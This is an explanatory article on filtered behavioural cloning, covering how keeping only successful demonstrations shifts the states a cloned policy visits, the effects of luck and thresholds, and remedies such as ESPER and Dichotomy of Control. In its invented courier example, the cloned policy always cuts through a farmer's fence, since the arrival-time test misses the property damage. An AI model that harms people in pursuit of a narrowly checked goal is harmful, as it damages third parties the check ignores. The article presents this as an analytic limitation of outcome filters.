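# How filtering human demonstrations by outcome changes the states a cloned policy visits

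## Cloning the human demonstrations that turned out well

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate recorded human actions. Engineers collect demonstrations, each a record of the situations a person met and what the person did in them, and train the model to predict the action from the situation. In filtered cloning, they first discard the demonstrations that ended badly. Roboticists use this method when some of their demonstrations are poor, and developers of language models use a close relative of it on text that the models themselves have written. Filtered cloning is also part of a safety argument, since a machine that truly behaved like the best tenth of human episodes would produce any harmful kind of episode at most ten times as often as humans do.

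Demonstrations that end well are a biased sample of what people do. A person may succeed because they made a good decision, because the task started out easy, or because nothing happened to go wrong, and a filter on outcomes keeps all three kinds of success. The cloned policy has to deal with hard starts and mishaps too. Its performance depends on which situations it gets into and whether the kept demonstrations contain anything useful for handling them.

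### The terms, on a delivery round

Suppose a van driver has a parcel to deliver by noon. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the van's location, the time, the traffic and the fuel level. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as turning left or stopping for petrol. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a in each state s a probability, written π(a | s). If the driver turns left at a certain junction on seven mornings out of ten, the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7 there. An *episode* is one run of the task, here from the depot to the customer's door, and the *horizon* is its actual or maximum number of steps.

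The *human policy*, π0, is the distribution of actions that the demonstrators take in each state, before filtering. This description is only approximate when several drivers contribute, because the turn a driver made at the last junction gives evidence about who is driving, and so about what they will do next. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, handles such mixtures by including the episode's full history so far in the state.

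Each step of an episode may earn a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, and the episode's *return* is the sum of these rewards. Some definitions, including the one in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. If a task simply succeeds or fails, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

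*Occupancy* is the expected number of visits to each state in an episode:

d(s) = E[ number of steps t at which S_t = s ]

If every trip passes the depot gate once and one trip in four stops at the filling station, the occupancies of those two states are 1 and 0.25. Each step in a state counts as a visit, so a van that waits at a red light for three steps makes three visits. Occupancy depends on both the policy and the world. A driver with different habits would take the same van down different streets, which would change the occupancies.

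### Copying the next action

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual procedure. A person steers the machine remotely, and at every time step the system stores a pair: the state, and the action the person took in it. The engineer then breaks the episodes up into one long list of such pairs, shuffles the list, and trains a neural network on small batches from it. For each pair the network produces a probability for every possible action, and the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the human really took. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 about 2.3, so training pushes the network towards the human choices. (For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one.)

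With unlimited data, the logarithmic loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the human frequencies. If the drivers went left 70% of the time, the ideal copy also goes left 70% of the time. The loss doesn't depend on which turning is better, so ordinary cloning reproduces both the demonstrators' mistakes and their good decisions as often as they made them.

Shuffling the list also removes the record of how one state led to another. During training, the states come from the human's driving, so a poor prediction on one pair doesn't affect the next pair. Once the copy drives, each of its actions affects the next state. Suppose it takes a bend a little too wide and ends up half off the road. The human drivers never drove there, so the network has no example to follow, and its next action is more likely to be wrong than it was on the road. That action may take it further off the road.

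*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it visits when it acts. *Compounding error* is the growth of loss over an episode when one mistake leads to unfamiliar states, where further mistakes are more likely. The terms often appear together, but *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) treats covariate shift as the cause and compounding error as the symptom. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports of the problem to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work, which introduced imitation learning.

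The first error can have many causes. Santana lists a network too small to represent the human's decisions, a dataset too thin to cover the variations of the task, noisy sensors, control delays, and a world in which the same action does not always have the same effect. The last matters most for filtered cloning, because it can put even a perfect copy of the human in a bad state. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a gripper that closes without securing the cup it was meant to pick up. If every demonstration in the training set shows a firm grasp at the first attempt, the set contains no example of what to do when the gripper is closed and empty. A network can then predict the recorded actions almost perfectly, even in held-out recordings, without having learned how to respond to a missed cup.

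### Keeping the episodes that ended well

The filter has two common forms, and Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) use both in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. When a task either succeeds or fails, they keep only the successful episodes, so if 100 of 300 episodes succeeded, they discard the other 200. When episodes earn graded scores, they rank the episodes by return and keep the top 10%. In both cases, they then apply ordinary behavioural cloning to the remaining episodes.

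The *kept fraction*, q, is the share of demonstrations that pass. Under a success test, q is the demonstrators' success rate, so a skilled team loses little data. Under a top-fraction rule, the engineer chooses q, and the standard for passing depends on the batch. The top tenth of a poor batch may not contain one good episode, while the top tenth of an excellent batch leaves out nine good episodes in ten. The two rules are more alike than they seem because, as Russo observes, a cut-off on return is also a yes-or-no test, based on score instead of success, though choosing the cut-off brings its own difficulties.

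Neither form evaluates the individual steps of an episode. Both keep every step of a successful demonstration, including any bad decisions, and discard every step of a failed one, even if only the last step went wrong. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a filter that instead uses a classifier to estimate the chance of success from each state. It averages these estimates over a demonstration and keeps the demonstration if the average passes a threshold, so a successful demonstration can still be removed.

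Filtering by outcome also requires a way to tell whether an episode ended well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup-washing robot, which may carry out every motion successfully and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own check. The filter can't remove episodes for faults that the check misses.

In the second form, lowering the percentage leaves better episodes but fewer of them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, called the method percentile behavioural cloning and tried the top 10, 25, 40 and 100% of their data. At 100% the method is ordinary cloning, and as the percentage approaches zero it becomes imitation of the single best episode. They used it to help explain another algorithm and did not recommend it as a practical method, because finding the best percentage required running each resulting policy and measuring its score.

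For *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Light, Liu and Hu (2024) recorded 100 episodes of trained agents playing each of three video games. The top 10% of episodes held about 19% of the recorded steps in Bigfish and about 8% in Jumper, presumably because good episodes run long in Bigfish and short in Jumper. So the filter changed the mix of states before any cloned policy acted, and by more than the 10% cutoff suggests. On the maps from the recordings, policies cloned from the top 10% scored slightly lower in all three games than policies cloned from every episode (1.79 against 2.32 in Jumper), but scores varied so widely that gaps of this size mean little. Each game also had a single demonstrator, whose good and bad episodes probably differed more in the map it was given than in how well it played, so filtering by outcome would have had little difference in skill to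 select for.

### Why the copy may beat the average demonstrator

Filtering is most attractive when the demonstrators vary in skill. Gammelli and colleagues present it as a way to use a broad set of demonstrations, many of them far from optimal, whereas plain cloning would need all of them to be good. Filtering requires only a label at the end of each episode, with no estimate of how good each action is and no trial and error by the machine, which can be slow or dangerous on a robot.

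With unlimited data, filtered cloning would learn the *success-conditioned policy*, π+: the distribution of actions that humans took in a state, given that the episode went on to succeed. Russo puts the idea as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". Bayes' rule gives its form, which Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

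π+(a | s) = π0(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the humans' chance of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is their average chance of success from s across the actions they take there. Filtering raises the probability of better-than-average actions in proportion to how much better they do, and lowers the probability of worse ones.

Suppose that at the customer's door half the drivers ring the bell and half telephone, and that 90% of those who ring hand over the parcel but only 30% of those who telephone do. Overall, 60% of the visits succeed, and the driver rang the bell in 75% of those. A copy that follows π+ therefore rings 75% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. It beats the average driver even though no label marked ringing as the better choice. It still telephones a quarter of the time, so it succeeds less often than a driver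 who always rings. Russo proves that, in general, the exact π+ never succeeds less often than π0.

The formula also implies that an action no human took in a state has probability zero under π+, because it has probability zero under π0. Filtering can therefore only reweight the actions people took in that state.

An engineer gets *the clone*, the policy a network learns from a finite filtered dataset. It approximates π+, perhaps well in some states and poorly in others.

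The same method is common with machine-generated data. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, as Brun and Sun describe it, developers sample many outputs from a language model, discard the low-quality ones and continue training on the best. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) applies this method to a robot in rounds. In each round, the robot attempts the task, its successful attempts join a growing training set that always includes the expert demonstrations, and training resumes on the whole set. The success rate rose at first and then levelled off. Each round adds data from states that the latest policy reached, whereas a fixed set of human demonstrations contains only states that the humans' actions led to.

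### The courier

The following example and its numbers are invented, and it can be worked out by hand. A courier has to drive a van from a depot to a town, either over a mountain pass or along a valley road. The human drivers behave as follows.

| State | Human action | How often | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | Take the pass | 50% | On time 80%, stuck 20% |
| At the fork | Take the valley road | 50% | On time 60%, late 40% |
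| Stuck on the pass | Wait for help | 90% | Late |
| Stuck on the pass | Cut through a farmer's fence | 10% | On time |

The drivers control which road they take and what they do when stuck. The rest is *luck*, the part of the outcome that comes from randomness in the world. Here, that means whether the valley has traffic and whether the van gets through on the pass. Cutting the fence is a *recovery*, a stretch of behaviour that takes an episode from a bad state to one where success is likely. It also damages somebody else's property, which a test based only on arrival time does not detect.

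A trip over the pass ends on time with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a trip through the valley with probability 0.6. The humans take each road on half their trips, so 71% of their trips are on time. A filter that keeps only the on-time trips would therefore keep 71% of them.

Suppose an engineer records a great many trips, deletes the late ones and clones a policy from the rest. The kept trips have their own occupancy, called the *filtered occupancy*, d+, and the cloned policy has another when it drives. The questions are which states that policy reaches and what it has learned to do there.

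## Exact analysis: the states in the kept demonstrations and the states the clone reaches

With unlimited data, the clone is identical to π+, and a little algebra gives both the states in its training data and the states it reaches. Any difference between the two comes from the filter, so collecting more demonstrations would not remove it.

### What the filter does to actions and to states

Humans in state s choose action a and go on to succeed with probability π0(a | s) × Q(s, a). Dividing by V(s), their probability of success from s, gives π+(a | s), the fraction of successful visits to s in which they chose a.

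The same reasoning works for the states. From s, humans succeed with probability V(s) regardless of how they got there, because the state includes everything that affects what happens next. So the expected number of visits to s that belong to successful episodes is d(s) × V(s). Dividing by the kept fraction, q, gives the expected number of visits per kept episode:

d+(s) = d(s) × V(s) / q

Filtering scales how often each state appears in proportion to the success rate of episodes that reach it. A state with an average success rate is as common in the kept demonstrations as in the full set, and a state with half the average rate is half as common. The filter therefore removes the largest share of training data from the states where episodes most often fail.

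If humans never succeed from a state, the filter removes it completely and π+ is undefined there. Russo avoids the problem by assuming that the chance of success is nonzero from every state. Brun and Sun delete such states and treat reaching one as the end of the episode, so their analysis doesn't cover what a policy should do there, even though a real robot can still end up in one.

### Copying the actions without the luck

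d+ can differ from the occupancy of π+ when it acts, because the kept demonstrations contain lucky outcomes as well as good decisions. A policy can repeat only the decisions, since outcomes are drawn again each time it acts. The two distributions are easy to confuse, and Russo warns that doing so leads to errors.

In the courier example, 82% of human trips over the pass are on time, compared with 71% of all trips, so π+ takes the pass with probability 0.5 × 0.82 / 0.71, or 0.577. In every stuck trip that the filter keeps, the driver cut through the fence, so π+ always cuts through when it gets stuck.

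| | Human trips | Kept trips | Trips π+ makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pass | 50% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Get stuck, if on the pass | 20% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Get stuck, over all trips | 10% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Cut through the fence, if stuck | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Arrive on time | 71% | 100% | 83.1% |

In the last two columns, the rows for the driver's choices (the road and the fence) match, while the rows that depend on the mountain differ. Humans got stuck on 10% of their trips, but the filter deleted nine in ten of those trips because they ended late. Once on the pass, π+ is as likely to get stuck as any other driver, and it takes the pass more often than the humans did, so it gets stuck on a larger share of its trips.

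The stuck state is thus 8.2 times as common in the trips π+ makes as in the trips it learned from. The largest such ratio over all states is the *mismatch factor*, M, which here is 8.2. (The main text of Russo's paper inverts the ratio, but the proof uses the form given here.) Russo's bound on how much an imperfect clone's errors can hurt performance grows with M.

In this example, nearly all of the improvement depends on what the policy does in the rare state, when the van is stuck. Out of 1,000 human trips, the filter keeps 710, and only ten of those include a stuck van. In 1,000 trips of its own, π+ gets stuck about 115 times. A clone that copied the choice of road perfectly but always waited for help when stuck would arrive on time 71.5% of the time, half a percentage point better than the humans. The other 11.5 points of the improvement come from an action that appears only in the ten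 kept trips with a stuck van.

### Selecting starts, actions and transitions

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, separates the effects of starts, actions and luck in a slightly different setting. He gives each step a yes-or-no variable, "optimal", which is more likely to be yes when the reward is higher. He then considers only episodes in which every step is optimal, which is a softer version of keeping the good episodes. The resulting distribution has separate factors for the start, the actions and the transitions, and the conditioning changes all three.

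For a filter on success, write μ(s) for the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Among the kept demonstrations these become:

μ+(s) = μ(s) × V(s) / q

π+(a | s) = π0(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

P+(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) / Q(s, a)

When we multiply along a successful episode, the values of V and Q cancel and leave the episode's original probability divided by q, which equals its probability after the failures are deleted.

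The middle line, the selection of actions, is the only one the engineer wants and the only one a policy can reproduce. The last line is luck, and it accounts for the whole mismatch in the courier example. A van on the pass gets stuck 20% of the time, but among kept trips over the pass this falls to 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.82, or 2.4%. The reduction, a factor of 8.2, is the chance of success just before the mishap (0.82) divided by the chance just after it (0.1). So the filter thins out states most where a good decision occasionally goes badly wrong. It favours such a decision, and π+ makes it more often, but the training data contain few examples of its bad outcomes.

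The kept demonstrations therefore understate risk. Someone who planned a route from the 710 kept trips would put the chance of getting stuck on the pass at about one in forty, when it is one in five. Levine describes a corresponding error in planning, in which an agent that treats the conditioned transitions as real assumes it has some control over the world and takes risks because it expects to avoid the bad outcomes. His correction keeps the start and transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy change. Filtered cloning on a plain success test does not make this error in choosing actions, because the 0.82 success rate that raises the probability of choosing the pass already accounts for the trips that got stuck.

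### Easy and hard starts

When an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the chance of success after the action equals the chance of success from that next state. V(s′) / Q(s, a) is therefore 1, and filtering does not change the transitions. Russo concludes that M is 1 in every such world and gives the example of text generation, where the state is the text so far and each new piece of text is added to the end.

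The conclusion needs one more condition, because the filter still selects among starts. The following counterexample is an original calculation, not Russo's. Suppose a van begins half its trips in an open yard and half wedged between two walls, and the task is to drive out without a scratch. The same steering always gives the same result. Human drivers succeed 90% of the time from the open yard and 10% of the time from between the walls, so q is 0.5. By the formula for μ+, 90% of the kept demonstrations start in the open yard and 10% between the walls. The clone will start between the walls half the time, five times as often as in its data, so M is at least 5 even though the transitions involve no luck. In a deterministic world, M is 1 if every episode has the same start, or if the engineer balances the kept demonstrations so that each start is as common in the data as it will be in use.

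This mismatch does not harm the exact π+. In a deterministic world, π+ repeats the successful human episodes from each start in their original proportions, and they all succeed again because nothing else can vary. It therefore gets out from between the walls every time, although humans got out one time in ten. A clone trained on finite data does worse, because only a tenth of its demonstrations cover a situation it faces half the time.

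Real data on mathematical problem-solving by language models show the selection of starts. Each question is a start, and the "demonstrations" are answers written by a model, not by humans. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined a widely used training set whose makers had sampled the same number of answers to each question and discarded the incorrect ones. The number of surviving answers to a question is then proportional to the model's success rate on it, as in the formula for μ+. The source questions had five difficulty levels, and the hardest level had the most questions. After filtering, that level supplied only 10.5% of the answers, the smallest share of any level, and 51.1% of its questions had no new answers.

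Newer models reduce this imbalance without removing it. In *Better, Faster* (2026), stronger models solved more questions correctly, but even the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 produced no correct solution for over 500 questions, and most of the solutions that passed were to easy questions. *Learn to Think* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that reason about images. On a difficult set of geometry problems, more than 40% of the questions had no solutions to keep.

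Tong and colleagues also tried balancing the filter by start, sampling answers to each question until they had 40 correct ones or reached a limit on attempts. In another version, they collected more correct answers for harder questions. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, their models outperformed models trained on a set of about the same size built in the ordinary way, so the ordinary filter's selection of starts probably hurts performance.

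The remedy requires attempts that are easy to collect. Tong and colleagues found that their small model could answer 90% of a set of test questions correctly at least once when given more than 100 tries at each. Human drivers would need nine times as many attempts from between the walls as from the open yard to produce the same number of successes. An engineer could instead give extra weight to the few hard-start successes already collected, which would correct their share of the training loss but add no new examples of how to get out.

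### Why the exact policy never does worse

Although π+ goes to states that its training data seldom contain, Russo's guarantee against doing worse than the humans holds from every state. The proof relies on a quantity he calls *action-influence*, which measures how much the choice of action affects success. It is the variance of Q(s, a) over the actions humans take in s, divided by the square of their average:

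I(s) = Var[ Q(s, a) ] / V(s)²

If every action in a state has the same chance of success, or if humans always take the same one, action-influence is zero.

Suppose a driver takes one action from π+ and then goes back to driving like the humans. The chance of success is the average of Q(s, a) under π+. Substituting the formula for π+ gives the human average of Q(s, a)² divided by V(s), which equals V(s) + Var[Q(s, a)] / V(s). The gain is therefore Var[Q(s, a)] / V(s), and as a fraction of V(s) it is I(s). A variance is never negative, so taking one action from π+ never lowers the chance of success. Russo shows that using π+ at every step gains at least as much as using it for one step.

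Action-influence also equals the size of the policy change, measured by *χ² divergence*. This divergence is the average squared difference between 1 and the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, weighted by the old probabilities. Under π+ the ratio is Q(s, a) / V(s), so the divergence is again the variance of Q divided by V². At every state, the relative gain from one step of π+, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are therefore equal.

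At the courier's fork, the two roads lead to on-time arrival 82% and 60% of the time. Taking one step of π+ there raises the chance of arriving on time from 71% to 72.7%, a relative gain of 2.4%. In the stuck state, one step raises it from 10% to 100%, a relative gain of 900%. Using π+ throughout raises the success rate from 71% to 83.1%, a relative gain of 17%, much more than the 2.4% guaranteed at the fork. Most of this gain comes from responding better when stuck.

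Russo uses the identity to show that success conditioning solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods maximize the improvement predicted from existing data while limiting how far the new policy moves from the old one, because predictions made in the old policy's states become less reliable as the policy changes. The engineer normally sets this limit, but in success conditioning it follows from the data and equals the total action-influence over the states in the kept demonstrations, with each state weighted by d+. The policy change is measured in χ² divergence, so adding probability to an action that humans rarely took uses up much of the limit, while dropping an action they often took uses little. Russo therefore calls success conditioning conservative.

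That description fits states where humans usually succeed better than states where they usually fail. Since Q lies between 0 and 1, action-influence cannot exceed (1 − V) / V. If humans succeed from a state 90% of the time, the maximum is about 0.11, and π+ must stay close to human behaviour. If they succeed 10% of the time, the maximum is 9, and π+ can completely reverse human behaviour. In the stuck state, humans cut through the fence one time in ten, while π+ does so every time. The filter also removes more of the data from these low-success states, so the policy may change most where the clone has the least data. Russo's claim that success conditioning cannot cause a dangerous shift of states applies to the exact policy, which has the right π+ probabilities even in states it reaches eight times as often as they appear in its data.

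An engineer can also use the identity to estimate how much filtering improved the clone without running new trials. The estimate is the average χ² change per episode between an ordinary clone's probabilities and the filtered clone's, computed at the states in held-out successful demonstrations. For the courier, the exact figure is a relative gain of 15.1%. This is below the true 17% because the calculation uses the human frequencies of each state, and π+ gets stuck and then recovers more often than the humans did. A more serious problem is that most of the 15.1% comes from the stuck state, which occurs in one kept trip in 71, so a held-out set of a few dozen trips might well miss it and show almost no improvement.

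### When filtering changes almost nothing

A guarantee against doing worse still allows almost no improvement, as Russo shows with a choice between two levers. The first succeeds 49.5% of the time and the second 50.5%, and the human policy pulls each half the time. Half of all attempts succeed, and 50.5% of those successes come from the second lever. So π+ pulls the second lever with probability 0.505 and succeeds 50.005% of the time. Always pulling the second lever would succeed 50.5% of the time, and enough data would reveal that it is the better one. Filtering therefore closes only 1% of the gap between the human policy and the best policy. Action-influence here is 0.0001, which correctly predicts the tiny gain.

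Repeating the process helps, but slowly. Brun and Sun prove that if each round's policy generates the episodes for the next round's filter, then under mild conditions the success rate converges to the best that any policy could achieve using only actions the original policy sometimes took. With the two levers, the odds of pulling the better one grow by about 2% a round, so their formula implies about 230 rounds before π+ pulls it 99% of the time. In problems with many steps, their upper bound on the number of rounds can be far larger, although they note that typical problems may need fewer.

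Brun and Sun also extend the guarantee to tasks with rewards along the way. In this version, each action's probability changes in proportion to the expected return that follows it. Keeping only the episodes whose return passes a cut-off is a different method, and the guarantee does not carry over to it when the cut-off favors lucky episodes.

### Demonstrators with different goals

In Russo's guarantee, π+ is measured against the average performance of everyone whose demonstrations went into the pool. This is a low standard if some of them were trying to do something else. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, analyse a method that labels each recorded episode with the outcome it reached, then trains one policy to reach any requested outcome. An episode aimed at one goal that ended at another is therefore treated as a successful demonstration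 of the second.

They show that this training does two things. It averages the behaviour of all the demonstrators in each state, whatever each was trying to achieve, and then raises the probability of the actions that tended to lead to the requested outcome. The reweighting is the same as in π+ and can only help, but the averaging can do more harm than the reweighting repairs.

In an invented example, half the drivers at a fork are heading for a bakery and half for a pharmacy. The left-hand road gets a van to the bakery before closing time on 60% of trips and the right-hand road on 40%. For the pharmacy, these rates are reversed. Drivers choose the better road for their own destination 90% of the time, so bakery drivers succeed on 58% of trips. In the pooled data, each road carries half the traffic. Cloning all the trips that reached the bakery in time gives a policy that turns left 60% of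 the time and succeeds 52% of the time. This is better than the pool's 50% average, as Russo's result implies, but worse than the 58% achieved by the drivers who were heading for the bakery.

Eysenbach and colleagues construct an example of the same kind, with one state and two equally common tasks, in which the trained policies earn about 13% less than the policies that supplied the data. More data or a larger network would not help, since the calculation already assumes a perfect fit. In another of their examples, with three actions and three tasks, repeated rounds of training produced the best policy for one task but left the other two with worse policies than they started with.

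Pooling demonstrations from people with different goals does harm where those people pass through the same states but need different actions. If they pass through different states, there is nothing to average, and if their goals call for similar actions, pooling helps by providing more examples. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on simulated goal-reaching tasks by comparing the standard method with a corrected one that divides out the averaged behaviour. The correction improved the median result by only 3% on the original tasks, but by 149% when they made some actions much more common than others, and by 62% when they did the same with goals.

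If all the demonstrators were pursuing the goal that the filter tests for, there is no averaging step and only the improvement remains. An engineer can come close to this case by recruiting people for a single task and giving them all the same instructions, but not by gathering old recordings made for various purposes and keeping those that happened to end in the desired state. Outcome labels alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of data apart.

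## Luck and the choice of threshold

Russo's guarantee that π+ does no worse than the demonstrators holds when the filter tests for what the engineer wants. A test such as "delivered by noon" can do this. When episodes earn graded scores, the engineer has to pick a cut-off, and an action that often passes it may still have a poor average score. A strict cut-off can favour actions that usually score badly but occasionally score very well.

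Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One always earns 10. The other earns 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so it averages 1. Suppose the demonstrators take each action half the time, and the engineer breaks ties between equal scores at random. Some arithmetic then gives the result of each filter:

| Episodes kept | Average return of the kept episodes | Share of them that gambled | Average return of the clone |
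|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.5 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Top 50.5% (10 or more) | 10.9 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Top 10% | 14.5 | 5% | 9.55 |
| Top 1% | 55 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Top 0.5% (only the 100s) | 100 | 100% | 1 |

The kept episodes look better as the filter tightens. The clone improves at first, falls back to the demonstrators' average when the filter keeps only the top 1%, and does worse than the demonstrators when the filter is stricter still. By the last row, the filter has removed every episode that used the better action.

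### Kept episodes that no policy could produce

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a similar example with three actions, which the demonstrators choose equally often. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other averages −5. If an engineer keeps only the episodes that earned exactly 1, the remaining data contain every safe episode and half of the episodes with the first gamble, a ratio of two to one. The clone therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17.

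This figure already assumes unlimited data, so more data would not change it. The clone outperforms the demonstrators, who average about −2.2. But every episode in its training set earned 1, and an action that always earns 1 was available.

In the kept episodes, the gamble never loses. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could generate such a set of episodes in the real environment, where the same gamble loses half the time, so it makes no sense to treat them as an expert's work. The exact analysis showed the same selection of transitions, with vans on the pass getting stuck less often in the kept trips than they actually do on the mountain.

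Their theorem says when the problem disappears. Let z be some outcome of an episode, such as "earned 1", and let the clone copy the actions from episodes that had outcome z. The clone reaches z every time if and only if, at every step,

P(next state | history, z) = P(next state | history)

where the history is everything that has happened so far, including the latest action. In words, knowing that the episode ended in z must give no information about how the environment's random transitions came out.

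For one direction of the proof, assume that transition probabilities are the same in the kept episodes as in the world. The probability of an episode is the product of its action and transition probabilities. The clone copies the action probabilities from the kept episodes, so it produces those episodes in their original proportions, and they all ended in z. For the other direction, suppose some random transition makes z less likely. Keeping only the episodes that reached z makes that transition rarer in the data than in the world. The transition occurs at its true rate when the clone acts, so some of the clone's episodes miss z.

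This works only if the clone's choices can depend on the history. An early draft of the paper claimed the result for policies that see only the current state, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. A person makes two yes-or-no choices in a row, and the state before the second choice doesn't record the first. Suppose the engineer keeps the episodes in which the two choices matched. Half of these are yes-yes and half are no-no, so a clone without memory chooses yes half the time at each step. Its two choices therefore match only half the time, even though the environment involves no luck. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, though they report that policies without memory worked well in their experiments.

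The theorem's condition is strict because it requires the outcome to occur every time. In the courier example, on-time arrival does not meet this condition because it depends on traffic and the state of the pass. However, π+ arrived on time more often than the human drivers.

### Tests on games with chance

Paster and colleagues tested these ideas in 2022 on *return-conditioned* policies. These are trained with each episode's return as its label, using the labelling method that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed, and the engineer requests a high return when the policy acts. With unlimited data, requesting a given return produces the same policy as cloning only the episodes that earned it. With finite data the two can differ, because the network may learn something useful from low-return episodes too.

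They compared this method with their own remedy, ESPER, and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average return that follows each action and deliberately underestimates it where data are scarce. The tasks were the three-action gamble and two games:

- In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it failed to block in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data came from a near-perfect player and half from one that always played in that column and hoped.
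- In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the player earned 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The data mixed random play with that of a trained expert.

The best possible average score is 1 in each task.

| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

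The paper reports a score of 0.8 for return-conditioning on Connect Four in its summary of results, but at most 0.2 in its discussion. A simpler network scored 0.24 with the same method, which supports the lower figure. If 0.8 is correct, return-conditioning beat CQL on this task.

The gambling result is close to the predicted −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. In the game 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy, as one would expect if the policy it approaches with more data is itself flawed. Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to involve luck, so the scores show that the failure occurs with real networks but not how common it is. They note that most standard benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the failure.

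### Averaging over the luck

ESPER replaces each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. In the gambling task, it would ideally put all episodes with the same action into one cluster, whether they won or lost. The clusters would then have average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5, and a policy asked for an average return of 1 would take the safe action.

In longer tasks the right clusters are not obvious, so ESPER learns them. One network reads a whole episode and assigns it to a cluster. A second network predicts the person's actions from the state and the cluster. Training rewards the clustering network when these predictions are accurate, which encourages it to group episodes by behaviour. A third network predicts the next state with the cluster as an extra input, and training penalizes the clustering network when the cluster improves the prediction. This discourages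 a cluster of winning gambles, for example, because it would reveal the result of the bet. Once the clusters are learned, ESPER labels each episode with its cluster's average return and trains a return-conditioned policy on those labels.

Paster and colleagues checked the mechanism by training several versions of ESPER with different settings on the gambling task. The versions whose clusters helped predict the next state performed worse. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and the adversarial training of its networks can be sensitive to settings. In a deterministic environment, luck plays no part in the outcome, so each ideal cluster contains a single episode and ESPER becomes ordinary return-conditioning.

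Dichotomy of Control, the method of Yang and colleagues, also separates what the policy controls from what it doesn't. It summarises the future of each episode in a learned code and trains the policy to predict actions from the history and the code. The code must have zero *mutual information* with the next reward and the next state, given the history and the action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, so the code can contain information about what the person was going to do but not about how chance events turned out. When the policy is used, the method samples many codes, estimates the average return of each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate.

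Yang and colleagues prove that if the constraint holds exactly and the networks fit perfectly, the recorded episodes with a given code have the same distribution as the episodes the policy produces when given that code. The states in the data then match the states the policy visits, so the mismatch factor M for that group of episodes is 1.

Dichotomy of Control criticises ESPER for allowing for luck in the transitions but not in the rewards, and for still telling the policy only an average return. Two clusters with very different behaviour may have the same average, and the policy will then mix them. In the paper's own tests on an icy grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, Dichotomy of Control and return-conditioning performed similarly when the data came from a fairly good player, but Dichotomy of Control did better as the data got worse.

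Both remedies lose some of filtering's appeal because they learn from failed episodes as well as successes and need extra networks to model the environment or estimate returns.

### How much luck a filter can tolerate

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound for tasks with a little luck. They derive it for return-conditioned policies and then show that cloning the top fraction of episodes obeys one of the same form:

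g − J ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here g is the cut-off, the lowest return that passes the filter, and J is the average return of the clone with unlimited data. H is the number of steps, each of which earns between 0 and 1. The other two terms express the assumptions:

- *Near-determinism*: each action in each state has a usual result, and ε is the highest probability that the next state or the reward differs from it. The starting state may still vary freely.
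- *Coverage*: from every starting state, the demonstrators pass the cut-off with probability at least α. (The formal statement reverses this conditional probability, but the proof uses the form given here.)

If a fraction α of episodes pass the filter, an accident of probability ε can account for up to ε/α of them, so luck matters more as the filter gets stricter. If ε is zero, the clone's average return is at least the cut-off. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which an accident can happen, and the other from the return the clone can lose when it does.

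In a task of 100 steps, a filter that keeps the top 10% makes α at most 0.1. If one step in 100,000 has an unusual result, the bound allows the clone to fall 1.2 points below the cut-off. With a filter that keeps the top 1%, it allows 10.2 points. If one step in 1,000 has an unusual result, the bound for the top 10% allows a fall of 120 points, which exceeds the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

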